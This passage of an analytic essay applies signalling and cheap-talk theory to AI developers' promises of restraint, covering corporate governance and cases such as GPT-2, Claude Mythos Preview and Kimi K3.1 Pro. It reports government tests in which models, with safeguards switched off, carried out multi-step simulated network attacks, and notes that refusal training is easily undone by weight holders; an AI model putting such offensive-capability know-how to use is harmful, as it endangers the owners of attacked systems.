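Other experimenters found a weaker effect. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* reports a stag hunt experiment in which both players could send messages. According to Charness, players announced cooperation 81 per cent of the time but cooperated only 42 per cent of the time. Without messages, they cooperated 19 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that a player who did not intend to cooperate no longer gained from the other's cooperation, players cooperated 77 per cent of the time. Aumann was therefore partly right. Promises worked less well when insincere players had a reason to make them, but they still increased cooperation.

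It also matters whether a statement comes before or after the decision it concerns. In another version of Charness's experiment, senders had to choose their move before writing their note, and the notes made much less difference. A company that offers to slow down after approving its next large training run is in a similar position. A regulator could reasonably ask when the company made its decision, as well as what it has promised.

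### Which game developers are playing

The same promise can be worthless in a prisoner's dilemma and useful in a stag hunt, so a regulator needs to know which game developers are in. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that choose how fast to improve their AI systems while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the leading company gets ahead of the safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, only a slower pace is stable. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. Promises seem most likely to matter at these intermediate levels, because the companies would break them when the risk is low and would slow down out of self-interest when it is high.

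Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can hide new capabilities from each other before deploying them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain restraint. In the table above, this would raise the payoff for racing while the rival slows down from 8. If that payoff passed 9, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, and the promise would no longer be self-committing.

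Two companies can both sincerely say "We will slow down if you do" and still keep racing if each is waiting for the other to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent and each company learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, so each would prefer to stop second, once it has confirmed this.

The model also includes a chance that the rival is a type that never stops. If companies have little trust in each other's rationality, they race until disaster comes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end, and with high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. A regulator that gave rivals slightly better information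 about each other might therefore see less restraint for a while.

A promise to stop if every competitor stops can also carry little information. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American developers could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A developer that agrees with him would expect never to have to act on such a promise. Sincere and insincere developers might both make it, so the regulator learns almost nothing from it.

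### When rivals suspect exaggeration

The developer has so far wanted to play danger down, but it could instead want stricter safeguards, perhaps because they would slow its rivals more than itself. With b = 0.12 in this direction, the boundary between the two messages moves from 0.74 to 0.26. "Higher danger" now covers almost three-quarters of the scale, so the regulator responds to it with safeguards of 0.63 instead of 0.87. A warning is therefore much less informative from a company that would gain from alarm than from one that would lose by it, while a reassurance is more informative.

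*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two AI laboratories that each have a private system for detecting dangers. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because a laboratory could gain if its rival slowed down, the rival may suspect it of exaggerating the risk in its warnings.

Each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, so it demands too much evidence before it will act, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after hysteresis, the tendency of some systems to stay as they are when conditions change. A laboratory that shares only its most alarming evidence, to make a warning sound more severe, can also damage trust in all the evidence the laboratories share. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to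 verify the evidence itself, so a laboratory with a real warning may have to help its rival check the evidence.

Belief also does not guarantee action. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces everyone of the danger. In its model of a nearly winner-take-all race, such an event may raise every company's estimate of the risk and still leave the pressure to deploy first almost unchanged. It slows the race only if it changes what the companies stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to impose liability. So if a regulator sees an industry warn of a danger and not slow down, that does not show that the warnings were insincere.

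### Relaxing the assumptions

Crawford and Sobel's results depend on assumptions that don't hold exactly for AI developers, including that the regulator knows b and its direction. Suppose the developer is equally likely to want safeguards 0.25 lower than the danger or 0.25 higher, and the regulator cannot tell which. A gap of 0.25 would prevent the developer's messages from conveying any information if the regulator knew its direction, but here two messages can still be informative. The regulator sets safeguards of about 0.31 after "lower danger" and 0.69 after "higher danger", and no developer would do better by switching its message.

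A regulator that knows a developer wants leniency treats any admission of danger as a sign of extreme danger, and responds so strictly that the developer won't admit anything. If the developer might instead want strict rules, the admission could be an exaggeration, so the regulator responds less harshly and the developer becomes more willing to admit danger. Uncertainty about a developer's motives therefore does not always hurt the regulator. This reasoning assumes that the two motives are equally likely, though. The more confident the regulator is that a developer leans one way, the closer it gets to the original problem.

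The model also has one developer speaking once, with no reputation to protect and no rivals, auditors or employees to contradict it.

Crawford and Sobel's theory also assumes that speakers will lie whenever lying benefits them. People in laboratory experiments tend to convey more information than the theory allows, though they convey less as their interests diverge from the listener's. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the same when eight AI language models played the speaker. The models conveyed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as in the theory's most informative outcome. They usually gave the true number plus their own bias, which a listener who knew this pattern could subtract.

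But the listener in that experiment was a statistical program that had learned from many messages how much the models usually understated, so candour put the models at less of a disadvantage than vagueness would have. A regulator could learn a developer's usual understatement in the same way only by comparing many past claims with what later turned out to be true. Developers release few major systems a year, and the truth about some may never come out.

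Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added a cost of lying to Sobel and Crawford's model. The cost may come from penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying, and it rises faster than the size of the lie. A number k sets its weight. The original results return when k is 0, and speakers come close to telling the truth when k is very large.

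In between, almost every speaker exaggerates and the listener corrects for it. For developers who want to look safe, the model implies that those with more dangerous systems understate the danger by predictable amounts, so the regulator can work out the truth. Those with the safest systems all claim no danger, the lowest possible claim, so the regulator can't tell them apart. If a developer's loss from lying grows with the square of the lie, as in the earlier example, Kartik's equations imply that the understatement approaches b/k. With b = 0.12 and k = 4, it is about 0.03, and only the developers of roughly the safest twentieth of systems claim no danger.

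This correction penalizes honest developers. If one truthfully reports a danger of 0.50, the regulator assumes the usual understatement and sets safeguards for 0.53. The regulator can't drop the correction only for honest developers, because it doesn't know which they are. If it dropped the correction for everyone, the others would gain by understating.

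## How can cost make a claim of restraint believable?

An honest developer can escape the correction in Kartik's model by doing something that a careless company would find too expensive. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains the logic with the example of employers who cannot see how able their applicants are. These employers can treat a degree as a sign of ability, even if the courses teach nothing the job requires, but only if able people find it easier to earn than other people do.

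Suppose a regulator's trust is worth 50 to any AI developer, because the regulator leaves companies it trusts alone. Delaying a release by six months costs a cautious developer 20, since it would have spent much of that time on safeguards anyway, and costs an opportunist 80, since it would have spent the time selling the model. If the regulator trusts companies that delay, the cautious developer gains 30 by delaying and the opportunist loses 30. Only the cautious developer delays, so a regulator that initially thought 30 per cent of developers were restrained can be sure that one that delays is restrained.

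The delay is informative as long as trust is worth more than 20 and less than 80. If trust were worth 100, perhaps because the regulator was about to impose very strict rules, the opportunist would delay too, so a regulator can make a signal uninformative by rewarding it too much.

A delay can also earn money. Suppose the company announces that its model is too dangerous to sell, and gains 40 from wide press coverage and from charging a few selected customers for early access. The opportunist's net cost falls from 80 to 40, which is less than the 50 it gains from being trusted, so both types now delay and the regulator is back at 30 per cent. With these numbers, any side income above 30 makes the delay useless as a signal. When Gizmodo called the news of Claude Mythos Preview an advertisement, it was in effect claiming that the side income was large.

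The relevant cost is therefore the net cost that a company indifferent to the danger would expect when it makes the decision. Outsiders rarely know this figure unless the company tells them.

### Four kinds of cost

In 1997 Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal that states can use to make their intentions believable, and the political scientist Kai Quek expanded the list to four in 2021. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applied Quek's list to AI. The four kinds differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the size of the cost depends on what the sender does later.

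| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Does it depend on keeping the promise? | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: only a developer that breaks its promise pays | A public pledge by the chief executive |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a large safety-testing facility |
| Installment cost | Later, at once or in stages | No | A contract for outside monitoring that it cannot cancel |
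| Reducible cost | Now | Yes: a developer that keeps its promise gets some of the money back | A deposit that a third party returns after some years |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tied his hands in this sense on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading. Hindustan Times (2026) reported his promise that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it needed to be confident that they were safe, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. Anthropic would suffer only if it broke the pledge, because employees, customers and journalists could then quote it. But Anthropic itself decides how much time it needs to be confident, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken its word, which makes the pledge a weak constraint.

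Sunk and installment costs can show what a developer is like but cannot bind it to future restraint. Money spent on a testing facility is gone whether or not the company later releases a dangerous model. The expense of OpenAI's new monitoring resembles an installment cost. But OpenAI could switch the monitoring off, so the expense shows how seriously the company takes the matter now and gives little evidence of how seriously it will take it next year.

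These costs also have a problem that *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies in a different setting, where the United States is trying to convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, because trust gives it time to reach a position from which it can attack. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would.

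The same thing can happen with the delayed release, even without publicity. Suppose trust lets the opportunist launch, in two years' time, a dangerous model that stricter rules would have blocked, and that this launch is worth 100. Trust is then worth 150 to the opportunist but still 50 to the cautious developer, which would never launch such a model. The opportunist will therefore accept a delay that costs it 80. A signal that tells companies apart by how they treat today's model can fail to show what they will do with a later one.

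Reducible costs make a claim of restraint more believable because how much the developer recovers depends on what it does later. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters, which are expensive now but reduce its losses if it goes to war as it has threatened. In Patell and Guest's version, the state instead recovers its money by holding back. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's AI example is investment in more interpretable models (ones whose workings people can understand). That seems a weak signal of restraint, since an interpretable model is easier to improve and sell whether or not the company keeps its promises.

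A deposit is a cleaner case. Patell and Guest discuss putting assets in escrow, which means handing them to an independent third party that returns them only if the depositor keeps its word. They see three difficulties:

- If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, an insincere depositor can wait for the date and then break its promise.
- A deposit small enough to be politically acceptable may be too small to deter anyone.
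- A country with overwhelming power might simply take its assets back by force.

To address the problem of timing, they suggest a deposit that the depositor can keep using, such as AI chips held in another jurisdiction and operated remotely. That could work for a company too, and a company could hardly seize its assets back from a government. The amount remains a problem. Anthropic's first day of trading pushed its market value to around $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times, so a $1 billion deposit would be about 0.05 per cent of that.

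### Removing the option

A developer could also make it impossible to break the promise. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action that permanently removes an option. Such a guarantee would hold even if the developer changed its mind, so it would not depend on anyone's character.

An AI developer can offer guarantees about what its system is able to do or about what it is willing to do. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data offers something like the first kind, and training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers something like the second. Refusal training is weaker, because users often find ways around it and anyone who has the weights can undo it cheaply. The developer always has the weights, so refusal training limits customers but hardly limits the developer.

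Filtering goes further, because to undo it the developer would have to train the model again on the missing material. Deleting the weights of a dangerous model would go further still, if the regulator could be sure that nobody had kept a copy. But the company could still train another model. These measures make a breach slower and more expensive without ruling it out. That may be enough, since Patell and Guest argue that rivals who doubt whether a dangerous advantage is possible need much less reassurance than a full guarantee.

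They also list reasons why a real guarantee would be hard to give. The other side would have to believe both that the AI systems it knows about lack the dangerous ability and that no unknown systems exist. A harmless system could help its owner invent something dangerous, so the guarantee might have to forbid much useful research. The system could also help build a successor that carries no guarantee. Preventing that would mean fixing behaviour across generations of systems, which conflicts with being able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. Special chips might enforce some limits, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that these could take several years to develop.

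### When keeping a promise pays

Most promises of restraint leave the option open, so what matters is whether the developer will want to use it. Let G be the gain from breaking the promise, q the chance that somebody detects the breach, P the penalty and R the value of the trust that the developer would lose. A developer that breaks its promise gains G for certain and loses P + R with probability q. If it cares only about these amounts, it keeps the promise when

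G ≤ q(P + R)

Suppose a developer would gain 100 by breaking its promise, but has a one in two chance of being caught, in which case it would face a penalty of 150 and lose trust worth 100. The expected loss is 0.5 × 250 = 125, which exceeds the gain, so the developer keeps its word.

Now suppose that capabilities improve and the gain grows tenfold, to 1,000, but nothing else changes. The expected loss is still 125. Even if detection were certain, the loss would be only 250, so the developer would still break its promise and pay the penalty. To make the promise believable again with a one-in-two chance of detection, the penalty would have to rise from 150 to 1,900. A fine fixed in dollars when the company made its promise would be far too small, but one that grew with the company's revenue might be large enough.

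The chance of detecting a breach depends on the promise, even within one company. Everyone notices when a developer puts a model on sale, so q is 1, and with the numbers above a company would keep a promise not to sell until the gain from breaking it passed 250. If outsiders would discover internal use only one time in ten, the company would keep a promise not to use the model internally only until the gain passed 25. A regulator could therefore reasonably believe a company's promise not to sell a model but doubt its promise not to use it internally.

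Escape clauses also reduce what a company stands to lose by abandoning restraint. A company that uses one has not formally broken its promise, so it faces no penalty and may lose little trust.

### Why reputation weakens near a decisive lead

The value of lost trust, R, depends on how long the developer expects to need it. Suppose trust is worth 25 a year, starting next year, and the developer gives each year 0.8 times the weight of the year before. Over an indefinite future this adds up to 25 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 100, the figure used above. A developer that expects to need regulators' trust for only one more year values it at 25 × 0.8 = 20. The expected loss from breaking the original promise is then 0.5 × (150 + 20) = 85, which is less than the unchanged gain of 100, so the promise is no longer believable.

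A company might reason this way if it expected a lead so large that rivals could not catch up and governments could not do without the company. It would then be tempted to break its word just when its systems were most dangerous.

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a decision-maker who relies on an informant who may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy has a reason to tell the truth for a while, because accurate reports on small matters make the decision-maker more likely to believe a later lie about a large one. A good record is therefore only partial evidence of friendship, since a patient enemy would also build one.

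Whether small kept promises should reassure a regulator depends on how patient opportunists are. Suppose again that the regulator thinks 30 per cent of developers are restrained. If opportunists break one small promise in five, a developer that has kept five of them has a 57 per cent chance of being restrained. If opportunists keep every small promise and wait for a big one to break, the chance is still 30 per cent. For a large company, publishing test results on time is a small promise, and a record of doing so doesn't show that the company would keep a big one, such as giving up a finished model.

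### Changing power and changing people

Patell and Guest describe two problems that make these difficulties worse. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that a signal a country sends today has to reassure its rivals about a future in which the country is much stronger. Costs that look substantial now may be trivial by then. In the promise-keeping condition, this means that G grows and R shrinks.

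Their type shift problem is that a state's preferences can change after it sends a signal. Governments change, and so do the people in them, perhaps especially when they are close to gaining great power. Theories of signalling usually assume that a state's preferences are fixed and that its actions reveal them. A signal that would be convincing under that assumption can therefore fail, even when everyone understands the present leaders correctly.

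The countries that Patell and Guest write about, like Fearon's states, have no authority above them, but a company has a government above it. A rival state that doubts American promises may consider a preventive war, whereas a regulator that doubts a developer can ask for a law. Patell and Guest also suspect that American voters would not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Customers and employees may well mind if a developer breaks a promise about their own safety. A state with a decisive advantage might stop caring what other states think, but a developer would still be subject to courts and police, unless the government depended on it so heavily that officials hesitated to use them.

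Both problems still apply to companies. The gain from breaking a promise grows with capability for companies as it does for states. Like the deciders in Vanberg's experiment, a new chief executive may not feel bound by someone else's promise.

Some of the remedies carry over as well. Patell and Guest value continuing diplomacy because fresh assurances give some evidence that aims have not changed. A regulator could similarly ask a developer to renew its commitments in public after a change of leadership, and note any hesitation. They also observe that rivals may need a promise to hold only until the balance of power shifts again. Likewise, a developer's promise may need to hold only until the regulator has the staff to test models or a law to replace the promise.

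### The delayed release of Claude

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner looked for costly signals that AI companies had sent. Their main positive example was Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Claude followed in 2023. They argued that by waiting, Anthropic gave up possible revenue, which they classified as an installment cost, and showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur. They were less impressed by OpenAI's attempt to signal caution with a system card, a document describing the risks of its GPT-4 model.

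The comparison caused a dispute at OpenAI, because Toner sat on its board. Altman complained to colleagues that the brief seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising a rival's, and wrote that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight", according to an email that the New York Times saw. Toner defended the brief as an academic analysis of how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of companies and countries. Her board seat is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

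There are two objections to treating Anthropic's delay in releasing a chatbot as a costly signal. First, Anthropic made its choice before anyone knew how popular a chatbot would be. The revenue it gave up looks enormous in hindsight, but the strength of a signal depends on what the sender expected to lose, and in 2022 that may have been modest. Second, the delay gave the company a reputation for caution that could attract employees and investors, so an opportunist might have made the same choice. Still, releasing first would probably have brought Anthropic a great deal of investment and attention, so it probably did give something up by waiting.

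Others have questioned whether the delay slowed anyone down. Some suspected that people at OpenAI had seen or heard of Claude before ChatGPT came out and had hurried because of it. This is speculation, and it bears more on how much good the delay did than on Anthropic's sincerity, since a company can make a real sacrifice for a measure that fails.

The label "installment cost" also seems doubtful. Revenue lost by waiting a few months did not commit Anthropic to wait the next time, so the delay was closer to a sunk cost. At most it revealed something about the people who ran the company then. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's argument that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and employees the impression that it would release only second-best models, but that it later released models it described as being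 at the frontier, beginning with Claude 3 Opus. Even if the critic is right, the first delay may have been sincere. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner caution that some signals are unintentional, and that companies may think about costs differently from the governments trying to interpret their signals.

### Promises with sanctions attached

A regulator might do better to let companies choose whether to make a promise, and to punish only those that break one. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled this arrangement in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In the model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. Careful development is slower and costs more, but careless development may end in a disaster that wipes out the developer's winnings. Over time, developers copy the strategies of those that do better.

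If careless developers move one and a half times as fast as careful ones and no one makes any promises, the outcome depends on how likely carelessness is to end in disaster. If that risk is below a third, careless development is best for the developers as a group. If it is above about 78 per cent, they are careful out of self-interest. Between these levels, all would be better off if all were careful, but competition leads them to be careless.

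Han and colleagues then let two developers agree, before they start, to be careful. If a developer signs and then cheats, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down, and a partner that punishes also loses some speed. Nobody punishes a developer that refused to sign. In the model, developers that sign, keep their word and punish cheaters do best across part of the middle range. Where the risk is low, developers that never sign and openly take risks do best. Punishing every careless developer there, signatory or not, would have suppressed useful innovation.

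Enforcement has to be strong for this to work. In one version, punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, and some developers signed, acted carelessly and survived. When punishment slowed the punisher only a little and the cheat a lot, such cheats largely disappeared.

Signing is informative under this arrangement because an opportunist can refuse without being called a liar. Safety frameworks are nearly the opposite, since people expect a large developer to publish one and no fixed sanction follows if the developer breaks it.

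Two features of the model favour its conclusion. Developers can see when their partner has cheated, which regulators often cannot do. A disaster also hurts only the careless company, so when Han and colleagues find that carelessness is sometimes best for everybody, they are counting only the developers. If a careless company could harm the public, leaving non-signatories alone would look much less attractive.

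### Company structure as a way of tying hands

A developer can also try to bind itself by changing who makes its decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a type of company whose directors must balance investors' profits against a stated public mission and the interests of people the company affects. This status mainly makes a promise easier to keep, because it gives directors a legal defence if they turn down profit for the sake of safety.

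Public benefit corporation status does little to make breaking a promise expensive. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026), the law requires a progress report at least every two years but no independent audit. Only shareholders can sue the board for neglecting the mission, and they need 2 per cent of the stock or shares worth $2 million. Shareholders are unlikely to object when the company puts profit ahead of its mission. Experts quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) add that Anthropic has wide leeway in choosing how to measure its benefit to society.

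OpenAI's certificate of incorporation is stricter on paper. CNA reports that it requires the board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security matters. But a formal power may have little effect if employees and investors resist its use. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors, who had no duty to make money for shareholders, dismissed Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that he returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and employees who held valuable equity, and that two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned.

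Anthropic's main device is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees who own no Anthropic stock. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) said that the trust would gain the power to choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. The trust helps with the promise-keeping condition by giving some influence to people who would personally gain almost nothing from breaking a promise. It also helps with the type shift problem, since the trustees can stay when executives leave. The trustees can elect and remove certain directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives them no direct power to dismiss Amodei.

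The company changed this arrangement before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It created a single share that gives its seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes the resulting board of seven:

- The trust elects three directors.
- Shareholders elect three, and the founders hold a majority of those votes.
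- The trust nominates the seventh, who may break ties, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control has to consent to the appointment or removal.

The trust formally chooses a majority of the board, but the founders can block its fourth choice. In DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, said the changes "watered down" the trust's authority but did not fundamentally alter the company's governance.

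Even before that, investors had a way to free the company from its constraints. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of investors remove the trustees. They think investors need some such protection because, they argue, when the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's gave independent guardians power over its mission, the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their purpose. A regulator will see the clause differently, since the investors most eager to use it might be those who wanted the company to release something the trustees opposed. The trust's lawyers write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that the majority needed to change the trust rises over time, which makes the kill switch harder to use.

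Anthropic's founders have also promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. A founder who keeps a fifth of any gain benefits less from breaking a promise, which would offset a fivefold rise in G, though not a tenfold one. But the pledge is itself a promise that could be broken, and someone who hopes to fund a large charity may want the company to be worth as much as possible.

The founders' votes protect them from shareholders who want faster releases, which makes it easier for them to keep a promise they believe in. But if they stopped believing in it, few people could make them keep it. Glenn Davis, the executive director of the Council of Institutional Investors, told DT Next that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves". A regulator's trust in the promise therefore depends largely on what it knows about the seven founders, and on whether the three directors the trust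 elects would learn of a broken promise in time to object.

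## What happened when developers said they were holding a capability back?

Nobody yet knows how Anthropic's founders will use their votes, but older claims that a company was holding something back are easier to judge, because outsiders have since learned things they could not have known at the time. For each claim, a regulator would want to know what the company said, who gained if people believed it, who could check it, and what came out later.

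### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs of text. It published only a small version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion. According to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019), OpenAI also withheld the code and training data because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news.

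In May OpenAI said it would release the model in stages. A medium version came first, then a larger one in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by OpenAI's researchers, says the gaps between releases gave them time to analyse risks and benefits as the versions grew.

OpenAI gained attention from the claim, and some people thought it had sought too much. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had also released a language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. By that reasoning, withholding GPT-2 was partly practice, and would have been worthwhile even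 if the model was harmless.

At first no outsider could check how dangerous the full model was. During 2019, several researchers rebuilt it in whole or in part, according to CSET. One of them, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of the decision to withhold the original. The rebuilding showed that the capability was real and that withholding it could delay others only by months.

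By November OpenAI had reported that people found GPT-2's output convincing and that others could adapt the model for misuse, but that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", as quoted in HotHardware's *OpenAI's Dangerous Text-Generating AI Goes Live*. This lack of evidence only weakly suggests that the warning was exaggerated, because the delay may have prevented some misuse and OpenAI may have missed some. A fair judgment of the company's sincerity also has to be based on what it could know in February 2019, when nobody had much experience with such models.

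In August, OpenAI had said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, could change its plan to publish the full model. It released the full model in November, after no such evidence had appeared. But it also acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, which meant that withholding GPT-2 could hardly have kept such models from the public. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process", so its own main reason for at least the last stage was to set a precedent.

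### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a more specific claim in April 2026. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers did not know about. It described three cases that the makers had already fixed:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it.
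- A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg sat in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing the problem.
- Several flaws in the core of Linux, used together, let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* lists the test results published at the launch. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6 per cent for Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also turned 72.4 per cent of the flaws it identified into working attacks.

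Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

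### Reasons to doubt the restraint, and reasons to believe it

The free use that Anthropic gave away through Glasswing probably cost it less than the headline figure of $100 million, which values that use at Anthropic's own prices. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to groups that secure open-source software. The free use introduced the model to some of the world's largest technology companies, which would later pay for it, so a careless company could have found the arrangement attractive too. Anthropic's real sacrifice was the income it gave up from general sales, and outsiders can't tell how large that was.

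Being believed also helped Anthropic with investors and lawmakers. By September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. The Mythos announcement served both aims. The two companies were also warning policymakers about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that companies with private weights stand to benefit from scrutiny of open ones. News that an AI model could break into most software made the warning more persuasive, whatever Anthropic intended.

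However, Anthropic made its claims easy to contradict. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux could have said publicly that the flaws were trivial or invented. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but reveals nothing about its contents. When the company later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had written the same text in April. This partly solves the problem of the Japanese army in 1904, which could not prove its strength without spoiling its plan. A hash lets a developer commit to a claim now and prove it once the proof is harmless, but until then it cannot show how serious the flaw is.

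Anthropic also played down how special its model was. Anthropic's Logan Graham said that other companies would release models with similar powers within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). A company interested only in advertising would have had little reason to tell customers that rivals would soon catch up.

### What testers found, and what Anthropic released later

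Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had been testing AI models' hacking skills since 2023 and could compare the model with its predecessors. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

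A harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview was a clear step up, but not the most alarming reading of Anthropic's announcement. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The model also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which included industrial control equipment.

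In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anthropic had continued to improve the model while keeping it off general sale. An official who relied on the April results would have underestimated the model within weeks.

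Graham's forecast about rivals also proved right. In December 2026 AISI reported on a tougher simulated network with automated security software and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took it over in every run they completed. The newer model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was responding to alarms, and a mistake in the network's set-up made entry easier. The December network differed from the April one, so the scores don't show how Mythos Preview compares with Astra. But within eight months a competitor had models that could attack more than weakly defended targets.

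Anthropic kept its word about the model it had named, Mythos Preview. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that the model was still not on general release in mid-November. By then Anthropic had already released two successors, on 9 June 2026 according to a personal website, mythos.one. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with a safeguard that passes high-risk requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 went to trusted partners, with some safeguards lifted. If that date is right, the public got a related model about two months after Anthropic's announcement. On 6 October the company widened access again, letting security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1.

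None of this contradicts what Anthropic said in April. Its promise covered only one named model, so the company could still sell the next one. It had also said it aimed to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and that it would try new safeguards on a less risky Opus model first. But a lawmaker who heard only that the model was too dangerous to sell might have expected a much longer wait.

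### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the full weights by 4 November. Nobody can recall published weights, so Moonshot could not restrict access later the way Anthropic does. It said it had instead cut the model's hacking skills by removing security-related material from two stages of training while keeping general coding tasks.

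According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by giving the model the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a compiled copy and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. To pass, the model had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of these tasks, and the released version solved 81.0 per cent.

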